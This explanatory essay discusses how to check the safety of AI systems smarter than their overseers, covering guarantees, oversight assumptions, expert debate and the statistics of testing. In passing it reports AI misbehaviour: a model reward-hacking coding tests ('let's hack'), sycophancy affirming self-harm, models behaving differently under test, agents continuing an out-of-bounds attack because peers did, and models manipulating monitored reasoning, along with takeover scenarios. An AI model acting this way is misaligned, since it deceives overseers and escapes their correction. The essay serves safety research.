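# Guaranteeing the safety of AI systems smarter than humans: why checking methods built for weaker systems may not transfer

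## What it means to check an AI system, and what changes when it is smarter than its checkers

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program, or a group of programs, that does tasks for which people need intelligence, such as answering questions, writing software, proving theorems or operating other programs on someone's behalf. Somebody has to check that it works as intended, as with any machine that people depend on. Engineers have long checked lifts, aircraft and power stations, but their methods mostly rely on the checkers understanding the job at least as well as the machine does it. This condition no longer holds for some AI systems, and several companies hope to build systems that exceed people at nearly everything. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI, therefore ask which ways of checking still work when a system is more capable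 than its checkers.

### Why the checking comes after the building

A lift controller is the small computer that determines when a lift's motor runs and when its doors open. An engineer writes each of its rules, such as "if a door is open, cut power to the motor". When the lift malfunctions, a technician can look for the faulty rule and correct it.

Developers make a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, quite differently. They start with a network of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers are random at first, so the network produces gibberish. Training software then gives the network a passage of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a very large number of repetitions on text from much of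 the public web, the network predicts well and has also picked up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. In a further phase, people or other programs score the model's answers, and the software adjusts the numbers again to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers choose the data, the scoring and the amount of training, but they don't specify how the model will respond to a frightened person asking for medical advice. They have to find that out after training. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that unexpected abilities and limitations often come to light only after a system is in use. It cites a case from April 2025, when OpenAI's own tests reportedly missed that GPT-4o had become so flattering that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including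 self-harm.

### Meeting the specification, and having the right one

Checking a system requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the lift, one line of it might read "the car never moves while a door is open". Verification means establishing that the system meets its specification, whether by proof, testing or argument. Validation means establishing that the specification is the right one. Bengio and colleagues give the engineers' traditional shorthand for the pair, "did I build the system right?" for verification and "did I build the right system?" for validation. A system can easily meet a specification that leaves out something people need. A controller that keeps the lift doors shut for ever obeys the rule about open doors but traps everyone inside. It would pass verification against that rule, and only somebody asking what people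 want from a lift would notice the problem.

Specifying how an AI system should behave is a large part of the difficulty of checking it. Some developers publish what they call specifications or constitutions, which describe in ordinary prose how a model should behave. Words such as "harmful" are far less precise than "door open", and as Bengio and colleagues point out, the same laboratory protocol in biology can serve a harmless experiment or a dangerous one. The score that developers use in training acts as a second, unofficial specification, and a model can satisfy it without doing what the developers intended. Bengio and colleagues describe a system whose developers scored its programming work by running tests on it. The system wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems, so checking its work against those tests would not have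 revealed the failure.

### Three strengths of guarantee

A guarantee here is a justified bound on how often, or whether, a system behaves unsafely, together with the assumptions the bound rests on. Guarantees vary greatly in strength, and the lift can illustrate three kinds.

A worst-case proof covers every permitted input. Suppose the lift serves ten floors. Its controller keeps track of the floor (10 possibilities), the door (open or shut), the motor (up, down or off) and which of the ten call buttons people have pressed (1,024 combinations), which makes 61,440 possible states. A computer can start from the lift's power-up state, follow every possible next step, and confirm that the lift never reaches a state with the motor running and the door open. This is a small example of formal verification, or mathematical proof that a machine can check. The result has no exceptions as long as its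 assumptions hold, and one of them is that the door sensor works. If the sensor jams, the lift may move with its door open, even though the proof is still correct for a lift with a working sensor.

A statistical bound comes from trials. Inspectors run the lift for 3,000 trips, picked at random from the kind passengers make, and see no failure. If the true failure rate were one trip in 1,000, a clean run would happen only about 5% of the time, so the inspectors can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. This is an average-case claim. It covers typical inputs from a stated distribution, so some rare sequence of button presses could still open the door between floors. It also depends on the test trips having resembled real ones.

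The third kind is a reasoned judgement of confidence. An experienced inspector studies the design of the brakes, reads the maintenance records, considers how similar lifts have fared, and concludes that this one is acceptably safe. She may say she is 99% sure. That number expresses how strongly she believes her conclusion. She did not calculate it from a sample of trips, and its reliability depends on her competence and on whether she has overlooked a way for the lift to fail.

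These kinds of assurance do not form a simple ranking. A proof that rests on a bad description of the lift shaft may be worth less than the opinion of someone who has climbed into it. Still, the first kind would be the most comforting for a powerful AI system, and it is the furthest away. Bengio and colleagues judge that current methods cannot provide strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced models, whether by proof or by other quantitative bounds. They add that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. Developers who release a model today therefore rely heavily on judgement, informed by tests that are not conclusive.

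### What "smarter than humans" means

The overseer is the person, model or procedure that judges a system's behaviour. Examples include a lift inspector, a panel of people scoring a chatbot's answers, and another AI system that reads those answers and flags the bad ones. The capability gap is how far the system's ability exceeds the overseer's on the task being judged. This gap varies by task, so the same system can be far ahead of its overseer in chess and behind in plumbing.

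A superhuman system outperforms the best human experts, either in a single field, as chess programs have done for decades, or in nearly every field. Many writers use "superintelligence" for systems that do so in nearly every field, and some define it more strictly. The glossary of the Singapore Consensus, for instance, reserves the term for AI that can do any cognitive work "far beyond human level".

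Developers have worried about this gap for some years, partly because overseers help train the models as well as check them. OpenAI warned in July 2023 that its methods for making models follow human intent depended on people's ability to supervise them, and that people would not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. If the people who score a model's answers cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training will reward both. Much of the research on scalable oversight, which tries to let a weaker overseer reliably judge a stronger system, addresses this problem.

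A recent example of a gap comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with an internal version of the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he acknowledged that he was presenting the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

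Mathematicians could still establish within a day that it was correct. Alpöge had written its 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that experts had already vetted the formal wording of the hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched it exactly, and several separate programs then accepted the proof. People validated a short statement that they understood, and programs verified the proof. The enormous gap in understanding the proof therefore did not carry over to checking it.

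People disagree about how much this reveals about AI in general. The achievement was a joint one, since Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude made the advances that he could not follow, and it came in a field where computers can check the answers. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, took a bolder view that same week. He argued that models now have the intelligence to greatly surpass people in every field and lack only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", as reported in *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026). That is an executive's forecast about his own industry, and the gaps he lists may not be small. For example, a chemist who can run an experiment has an advantage over a model that cannot. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* describes superintelligence as still hypothetical, with no agreed threshold for its arrival,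 and notes that current systems make basic errors in projects with many steps.

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on the capability gap between future superintelligence and people. They suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But perplexity measures only the model, so it doesn't by itself measure the gap. Altman and Brockman seem to allow for this, since they would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. However, they did not say where that threshold should be or who would check that companies respect it, as Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

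As of late 2026, AI systems are superhuman in some fields, and research mathematics may be becoming one of them, but nobody has demonstrated a generally superhuman system.

### What ordinary checking takes for granted

When an inspector certifies a lift, she relies on four assumptions that are too obviously true of lifts to need mentioning.

1. *The overseer can recognise a bad output.* Anyone can see that a lift has stopped between floors. A more capable system could produce a plan or a piece of software with a flaw that its overseer has no way of finding.

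2. *The people checking can foresee the situations that matter.* Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it; a lift that passed its tests in a quiet office block may then go into a hospital, where porters wedge the doors open with beds. A more capable system could create such situations itself, by finding courses of action that had not occurred to any tester.

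3. *The system's behaviour does not depend on whether someone is testing it.* The lift responds to the inspector's finger on the button exactly as it does to a passenger's. A more capable system could work out from small cues that it is under test and behave well until the test is over.

4. *People can survive a failure and correct its cause.* After a lift accident, investigators find the fault and the manufacturer repairs every lift of that model. A more capable system could do damage that nobody can reverse, or prevent people from switching it off and repairing it.

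These assumptions can fail separately and at different levels of ability. A model does not need superhuman skill to tell a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that some current models already do this and adjust their behaviour accordingly. An overseer may become unable to recognise bad output in one field but still recognise it in all the others. Whether people can recover from a failure depends on both how intelligent the system is and what it can access. The Singapore Consensus distinguishes intelligence from autonomy (independence of action) and from generality (breadth). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly capable in its one field and easy to control. A future car that drove better than any human would pose a negligible risk of escaping control, because it could only drive. Systems that combine all three properties are the hardest to control.

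The three strengths of guarantee depend on the four assumptions to different degrees. A worst-case proof about a system's behaviour would hold both in tests and outside them, so it would not need the third assumption, but someone would still have to foresee what belongs in the specification. A statistical bound needs the second and third because it extends what testers saw to cases they did not see. Expert judgement depends most on the first because the expert is the overseer. The fourth assumption has more to do with how strong a guarantee people need. A building's owner can accept a small, well-measured chance that the lift will fail, because it can be repaired. Some researchers argue that nobody should accept that kind of risk from a system whose first serious failure might be impossible to correct, and that its developers should have to supply a guarantee before they switch it on.

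## Why some researchers demand a guarantee, and why others do not

Some researchers demand a guarantee because they expect that a sufficiently capable AI system could do harm that nobody can undo. Many others share the worry but reject the demand, and would rather keep finding and fixing faults in a long series of systems, each a little stronger than the last. Both groups are arguing about alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what people would regard as the right thing. They disagree about how much anyone can learn about it while mistakes can still be corrected.

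### The argument and where it comes from

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A generally superhuman system could cause irreversible harm, for example by taking control of the institutions and machinery that people would need in order to stop it.
2. People normally make technology safe by trial and error, which cannot correct a failure that leaves nobody able to try again.
3. Overseers cannot recognise every bad action of such a system in time to block it.
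4. Developers must therefore establish that the system is safe before they let it act, and to a high standard.

The third premise is necessary because if overseers could spot every dangerous action in advance, they could veto each one and would need no guarantee about the system as a whole.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known source of the second premise. In a TED talk, he called it "a large ask" to get an unprecedented engineering problem right "on the first critical try". A try is critical when the system is strong enough that a failure would kill everyone or permanently remove people from control. Developers may have learned from a thousand earlier tries with weaker systems, but they learn nothing useful from a critical try that fails. Yudkowsky had made this argument at length in 2022, and he and his colleague Nate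 Soares presented it to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In blog posts in the 2010s, he argued that good average performance is not enough when one failure can do irreversible damage, so developers also have to work on how a system behaves in the worst case.

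OpenAI started from the third premise when it announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, but it did not conclude that safety had to be proved. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use it and a great deal of computing power to align stronger systems step by step. To check its methods, the team meant to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether the methods detected them. OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

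### How rare the failures would have to be

It is possible to put a number on "a high standard". Suppose a system takes N consequential actions, meaning actions through which it could cause a catastrophe, and each has the same small chance p of causing one. A single action goes well with probability 1 − p, and all N go well with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

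1 − (1 − p)^N

which is very close to N × p as long as that product is small.

If ten million people each give the system a hundred consequential tasks, it performs a billion tasks in total. If each task has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. Keeping that chance under 1% requires a risk per task of about one in a hundred billion.

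That standard is far stricter than commercial aviation's record, which Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, gives as about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. At that rate, a billion flights would include around 60 fatal accidents. To meet the standard, the AI system would have to be some 6,000 times more reliable per action than an airliner is per flight. Trials alone could not realistically confirm that level of reliability, since it would take hundreds of billions of them without a failure.

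The formula treats the actions as independent, but copies of one model share their flaws, so their actions are not independent. Even without independence, the risk never exceeds N × p, so one in a hundred billion is always strict enough, though it may be much stricter than necessary. For example, there might be a 1 in 200 chance that training has left the model with a hidden flaw that leads to catastrophe when some rare trigger occurs. If a model without the flaw never fails, the total risk cannot exceed 0.5%, however many billions of actions the model takes. People then need to know how likely the flaw is to exist, and a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence about that if the trigger has not yet come up.

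Safeguards that share flaws can also fail together. If a system is monitored by a copy of itself, both may go wrong at the same moment. One agent's misbehaviour can also make another's more likely. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent, which acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

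The value of p can also change. Großmann points out that a system that can copy itself could spread a single failure widely, and that competition may favour systems whose behaviour has drifted in harmful directions. But operators can reduce N. If they ensure that only a thousand of a system's actions could cause a catastrophe, a p of one in 100,000 is enough to keep the overall risk under 1%. The required p therefore depends heavily on how much power people give the system.

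### Whether smaller failures come first and teach enough

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, disputes the first premise as it is usually stated. He argues that the damage a hostile system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. By his account, North Korea has more than 50 nuclear bombs and might have ruled the world with that arsenal 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Likewise, he argues, a misaligned superintelligence would doom humanity if it were the only superintelligence, but one among many would face defenders with superintelligent help. Barak makes this conditional on the aligned systems dominating the misaligned ones. That condition is demanding, because someone would have to establish that the defending systems are on people's side, which is the original problem again, and systems that came out of similar training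 might all share the same flaw.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and he agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn about alignment beforehand by building small-scale versions of the failures they fear, including models that behave well only to deceive their developers, and testing remedies on them. He also expects developers to keep training systems as their intelligence gradually rises, so no method would have to work across one sudden leap from weak to dangerous systems.

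Barak likewise does not expect a single moment when AI becomes generally as capable as people. Systems will be strong at some tasks and weak at others, companies will adopt them unevenly, and the change may be recognisable only in retrospect, as recessions are. He therefore wants many layers of protection, and he values detection above prevention. A person seeking dangerous help from a model that merely refuses bad requests has to succeed only once. If the operator also looks for suspicious patterns, that person has to avoid detection on every query, and the operator learns from each attempt it catches. The case for gradual correction is that many small failures occur early, and fixing them lowers p before the stakes rise.

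Aviation became safe this way, but slowly. Barak notes that the fatality rate per distance flown took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold, and he does not think AI has 50 years. He compares its progress to going from bicycles to spaceships within a decade. Christiano argues that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so the failures they meet may not force them to solve it until it is too late.

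A deeper objection is that small failures may not teach enough about the decisive one. In the essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky contrasts AI with cars, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of a real one and the worst outcome tends to be a few accidents and a recall. AI systems are tested while people are still in charge, and nobody can safely test how a system would behave with a real opportunity to take control permanently. Karnofsky compares this to King Lear, who judged his daughters by how they treated him while he still had a kingdom to give away. Gradual correction works well against failures that resemble earlier ones. Its supporters assume the decisive failure would resemble them, while its critics doubt this, and experience with weaker systems cannot fully settle the disagreement.

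### Whether checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, has answered the third premise by arguing that judging a piece of work is generally easier than producing it. Christiano argued in 2022 that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain", citing practical experience in research and development. If they are right, an overseer can judge what the stronger system invents without having to invent it, and oversight could still work across a fairly large capability gap.

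Sudoku is an especially clear example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Filling in a hard grid may take an hour, but to check a finished one, you only need to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has replied that the rule breaks down when flaws are subtle. For example, a reviewer can quickly confirm that a login program admits a user with the right password. Confirming that it never admits anyone else is much harder, because she has to rule out every possible sequence of inputs, including ones she hasn't thought of, while someone hiding a back door needs only one that works. Sudoku doesn't have this problem because its rules list everything a correct grid must satisfy.

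Even honest work by experts can contain flaws that go unnoticed for years. MD5 computes a short fingerprint of a file, which people used to detect tampering. Barak mentions that researchers knew of weaknesses in it by 1996, that practical attacks appeared in 2004, and that many systems still relied on it as late as 2020. He tells the story to show how slowly people adopt better practices, but it also illustrates Wentworth's point, because MD5 was in wide use while researchers were still discovering its flaws.

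A check is less reliable if the producer is trying to pass it. Karnofsky imagines that developers change their training and then find fewer cases of a model deceiving them. The model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deception or at working out when it would get caught. The developers would see the same drop in each case. He compares this to the case of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean until investigators uncovered his doping more than five years after his last Tour de France win.

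Leike and Wentworth are each right about some tasks. Checking is easy when somebody can write a complete test for a good result in advance, and hard when "good" means that no flaw exists anywhere. An overseer could accept only kinds of output that are easy to check. That would be safer but rule out much of what people want from a superhuman system, such as advice on economic policy or a plan for a company.

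Checking a design may be much easier than producing it and still be beyond any human. Christiano himself seems more worried about this than he was in 2022. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he predicted that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they would have to use AI to review other AI. The reviewing systems would then need checking too.

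### Großmann: a task with no end

MIRI argued in 2026 that the only reasonable response to the risk of extinction is to halt AI development until somebody solves the alignment problem. Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, disagrees with this conclusion because he thinks it treats alignment as something people can solve once, after which development can safely resume. He argues that alignment is not a property of a model that anyone can verify and then rely on.

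Großmann first argues that the target of a guarantee is not fixed. People disagree about values, their values change, and the widespread use of AI may itself change them. The relevant facts can change too. Großmann describes a drug company that uses an AI system to improve a protein interaction for a treatment, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. If a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, the same help becomes dangerous. An inspector who had already approved the system would have relied on facts that had since changed.

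Großmann argues that even if people agreed on a fixed target, general guarantees of meeting it would be out of reach, partly because of mathematical limits on what anyone can verify, and that rare failures add up over millions of uses. Even a system that met its target perfectly could do harm in combination with others. He cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which groups of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethical criteria. Sheer quantity can also cause harm. A public office that can handle a few hundred comments on a planning proposal may be overwhelmed by a million, even if each one is legitimate. Großmann therefore wants developers and institutions to monitor the effects of AI continuously, keep reassessing which uses to restrict, and prepare to recover from damage.

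This is a serious objection to any promise that a system will always respect "human values". It has less force against a narrow specification, such as that a system never copies itself to computers outside the laboratory. Großmann accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He replies to those who care only about catastrophes that nobody can list in advance all the ways one might happen. That may well be true, but continuous adaptation works only while people are still able to adapt, and the second premise is about losing that ability. His point that rare failures add up is also a reason to demand more assurance before a system goes into use.

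### What people inside the field said in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several people with a close view of the leading AI companies spoke unusually bluntly about safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Pachocki, 2026).

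Pachocki argues that developers have no satisfactory theory of generalization, which would explain how a model extends what it learned in training to new situations. He thinks they are unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI, so they depend on watching what models do. OpenAI's main approach has been to monitor the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Pachocki reported that the company could rely on this less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other systems, have become better at manipulating their chain of thought, and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

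After a colleague resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade (Fortune, 2026). He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Singh, *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*). In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he had described most current language models as pretty well aligned, and he expects the trouble to come from later ones.

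In November, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation by then, but he was speaking for himself. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By this he meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thought the chance would be about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and he hoped more caution would make it much lower. He called the available fixes promising but partial.

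He also made clear that these figures did not come from a quantitative model. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he had estimated in September that the risk of a catastrophic loss of control was 4% within one year and 15% within three, and he described these estimates as personal judgements. Such numbers resemble the lift inspector's "99% sure". They show how worried a well-informed person is, but nobody can check them against a record of past takeovers.

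Other insiders have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. None of these estimates offers much of a guarantee when informed people differ so widely and one of them can revise his own figure so sharply. Barak (2026), in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, took a middle position in March. He saw models becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

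### Proof, or a low risk with good evidence behind it

People who want strong assurance before a system goes into use differ on what form it should take. Some want proof, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He argued in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* that, because AI will exceed human abilities and people must stay in control, the only option is AI that is provably beneficial. Dalrymple and others have proposed calculating a numerical bound on the risk. They would combine a world model, which mathematically describes how a system's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification and a program that verifies one against the other. Großmann objects that the bound would be only as good as the world model, and that an accurate model of an open and changing world is a lot to assume.

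People often demand a guarantee because of Yudkowsky's argument, but he has written that he is not asking for proof or certainty. He says he would accept a system capable of some enormous feat of engineering if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers are nowhere near meeting even that standard.

Most people at the AI companies who discuss the matter publicly want a low estimate of risk supported by good evidence. Barak would like developers to be able to make a system comply with its specification to any number of "nines" by spending more on safety as the stakes rise, though he says nobody knows how to do this today. On this scale, 99.9% is three nines, and the standard of one catastrophe in a hundred billion actions is eleven. Pachocki wants companies to build safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, for each more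 capable generation of systems, and to hold back further scaling when they are not confident enough.

Anthropic made an early attempt at such an estimate in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report examined whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers, and METR, an independent AI evaluator, published its own review. This scrutiny makes the estimate considerably stronger evidence than the company's word alone, but the estimate covers the models Anthropic had in use in the summer of 2025, which were not generally superhuman.

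The evidence is thinner for stronger systems. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go off the rails. Part of the difficulty is that relevant data is private. Christiano told his Toronto audience that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic going through private data on how fast AI was speeding up its own development. Infobae reports that they reached a conclusion similar to his but could not publish their results.

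## Testing: what a finite number of trials can show

Most of the evidence developers have for a low estimate of risk comes from tests. They ask a model thousands of questions, hire people to provoke it into misbehaving, or let it work in a simulated office and review what it did. In each case they observe a limited number of situations and draw a conclusion about the ones they did not try. Statisticians have exact methods for this inference, which show how strongly a record without failures supports a low estimate of risk.

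### What a clean run establishes

Suppose a system has the same small chance p of failing on every trial, and the outcome of one trial does not affect another. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have just seen a clean run can ask how high p would have to be for that run to be surprising. By convention they call a result surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time, so they solve

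(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in n independent trials can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The lift inspectors' 3,000 trips without a failure therefore gave them a bound of one in 1,000. Testers who want 99% confidence replace the 3 with 4.6.

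Keeping the risk of catastrophe under 1% over a billion tasks requires a failure rate of about one in a hundred billion. By the rule of three, testers would need 300 billion trials without a catastrophe to support that figure. A laboratory running a thousand trials a second would take nine and a half years.

Somebody also has to decide whether each trial was a failure. If a person spent one minute on each, the reviewing would take about 2.5 million working years. A program could do it faster, but its mistakes weaken the result. If it misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate from the same clean run is twice as high. If it never detects some kind of failure, the run gives no bound on that kind. A capability gap can therefore weaken testing, because an overseer who cannot recognise a bad output will count it as a pass.

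The trials must also be independent draws from the conditions in which people will use the system. Three hundred billion rewordings of the same thousand questions might provide little more evidence than a thousand trials.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before there were chatbots to test. Civil aviation commonly required that a critical computer cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less strict than it sounds. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate that even if the computer meets this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

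In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to check such a requirement. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would wait 114 years.

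Engineers had hoped to do better by learning from repairs. They run a program until it fails, fix the fault, and repeat, plotting the falling failure rate and extending the curve to predict how reliable the program will become. This method is a mathematical version of the hope that people can make AI safe by correcting it as they go. Butler and Finelli applied the method to a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

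The returns diminish because testing finds large faults early and leaves small ones hidden. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. No test would find those, but a million copies of a program together run for 5,000 years in less than two days, so users may find them very soon after release. A bad repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time again.

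### What earlier evidence can add

Besides its test results, people usually know who built a system, by what method, and how similar products have fared. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much this knowledge could add, using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. An observer with no initial opinion who has watched a system run for T hours without failing should give it a probability of T/(T + t) of lasting another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting a million more. To give it an even chance of lasting a million more hours after that test, an observer must have given it almost that chance before the test began.

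A good record with earlier products could justify some of that belief. If a developer's last n products all turned out to be safe, and the observer had no prior opinion, the probability that the next one is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe generations of a model, the eleventh would still have a one in twelve chance of being unsafe. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini considered this assumption optimistic for ordinary software, and it is worse for a model built to do what earlier models could not.

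Testing the parts of a system separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together, but the results may not combine into a reliable figure for the whole system. Suppose a model attempts something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks and a separate monitor misses one attempt in a million. Clean runs of 300,000 tasks and 3 million staged attempts would be enough to support these two figures, and multiplying them gives a combined failure rate of one in 100 billion tasks. The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is at least as good at catching the model's real attempts as the staged ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote several versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Measuring directly how often the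 model and the monitor fail together would take 300 billion trials.

Very reliable software exists. The Bell system's telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using very many of them, which doesn't help someone who needs to know how reliable a system is before using it.

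Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set one ceiling on the reliability that testing can show for every system, since the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. By then, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifted to whether the simulator and the program judging the results could be trusted. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli's figures are somewhat encouraging for systems that act rarely. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test ten inputs a second, they could check the aircraft requirement in about 16 months. Similar testing might be feasible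 for an AI system that people allowed to make only a few high-stakes decisions, if all of them were of a kind that a simulator could reproduce.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A simple count of failures doesn't measure how close the model came to failing in the trials it passed. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model asked the same question 1,000 times may refuse 999 times and give one dangerous answer. A tester who asks once will probably see a refusal and record a pass.

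In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They estimate this for each test query, either by giving the model the query many times or by reading off the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. Then they look at how the highest probability grows as they add queries.

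For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries gets a dangerous answer one time in 1,000 (10⁻³), and the worst of 1,000 queries does so one time in 100 (10⁻²). With ten times as many queries, the size of the exponent fell by a third, from 3 to 2. The method assumes that it will fall by a third with every further tenfold increase, to 1.33 and then to 0.89. It therefore predicts that the worst of 10,000 queries will get a dangerous answer about 5% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. A developer could make this prediction from 1,000 queries, even if nearly every answer had been a refusal.

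Jones and colleagues transform the ten highest values with two logarithms, then fit a straight line to them. This shape comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest of many random quantities behaves. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

The researchers tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also tried 100,000 different sets of standing instructions for an AI assistant, to see whether any would lead it to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest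 probability were off by 0.05 on average. This second test used multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may differ from what it does when it can act.

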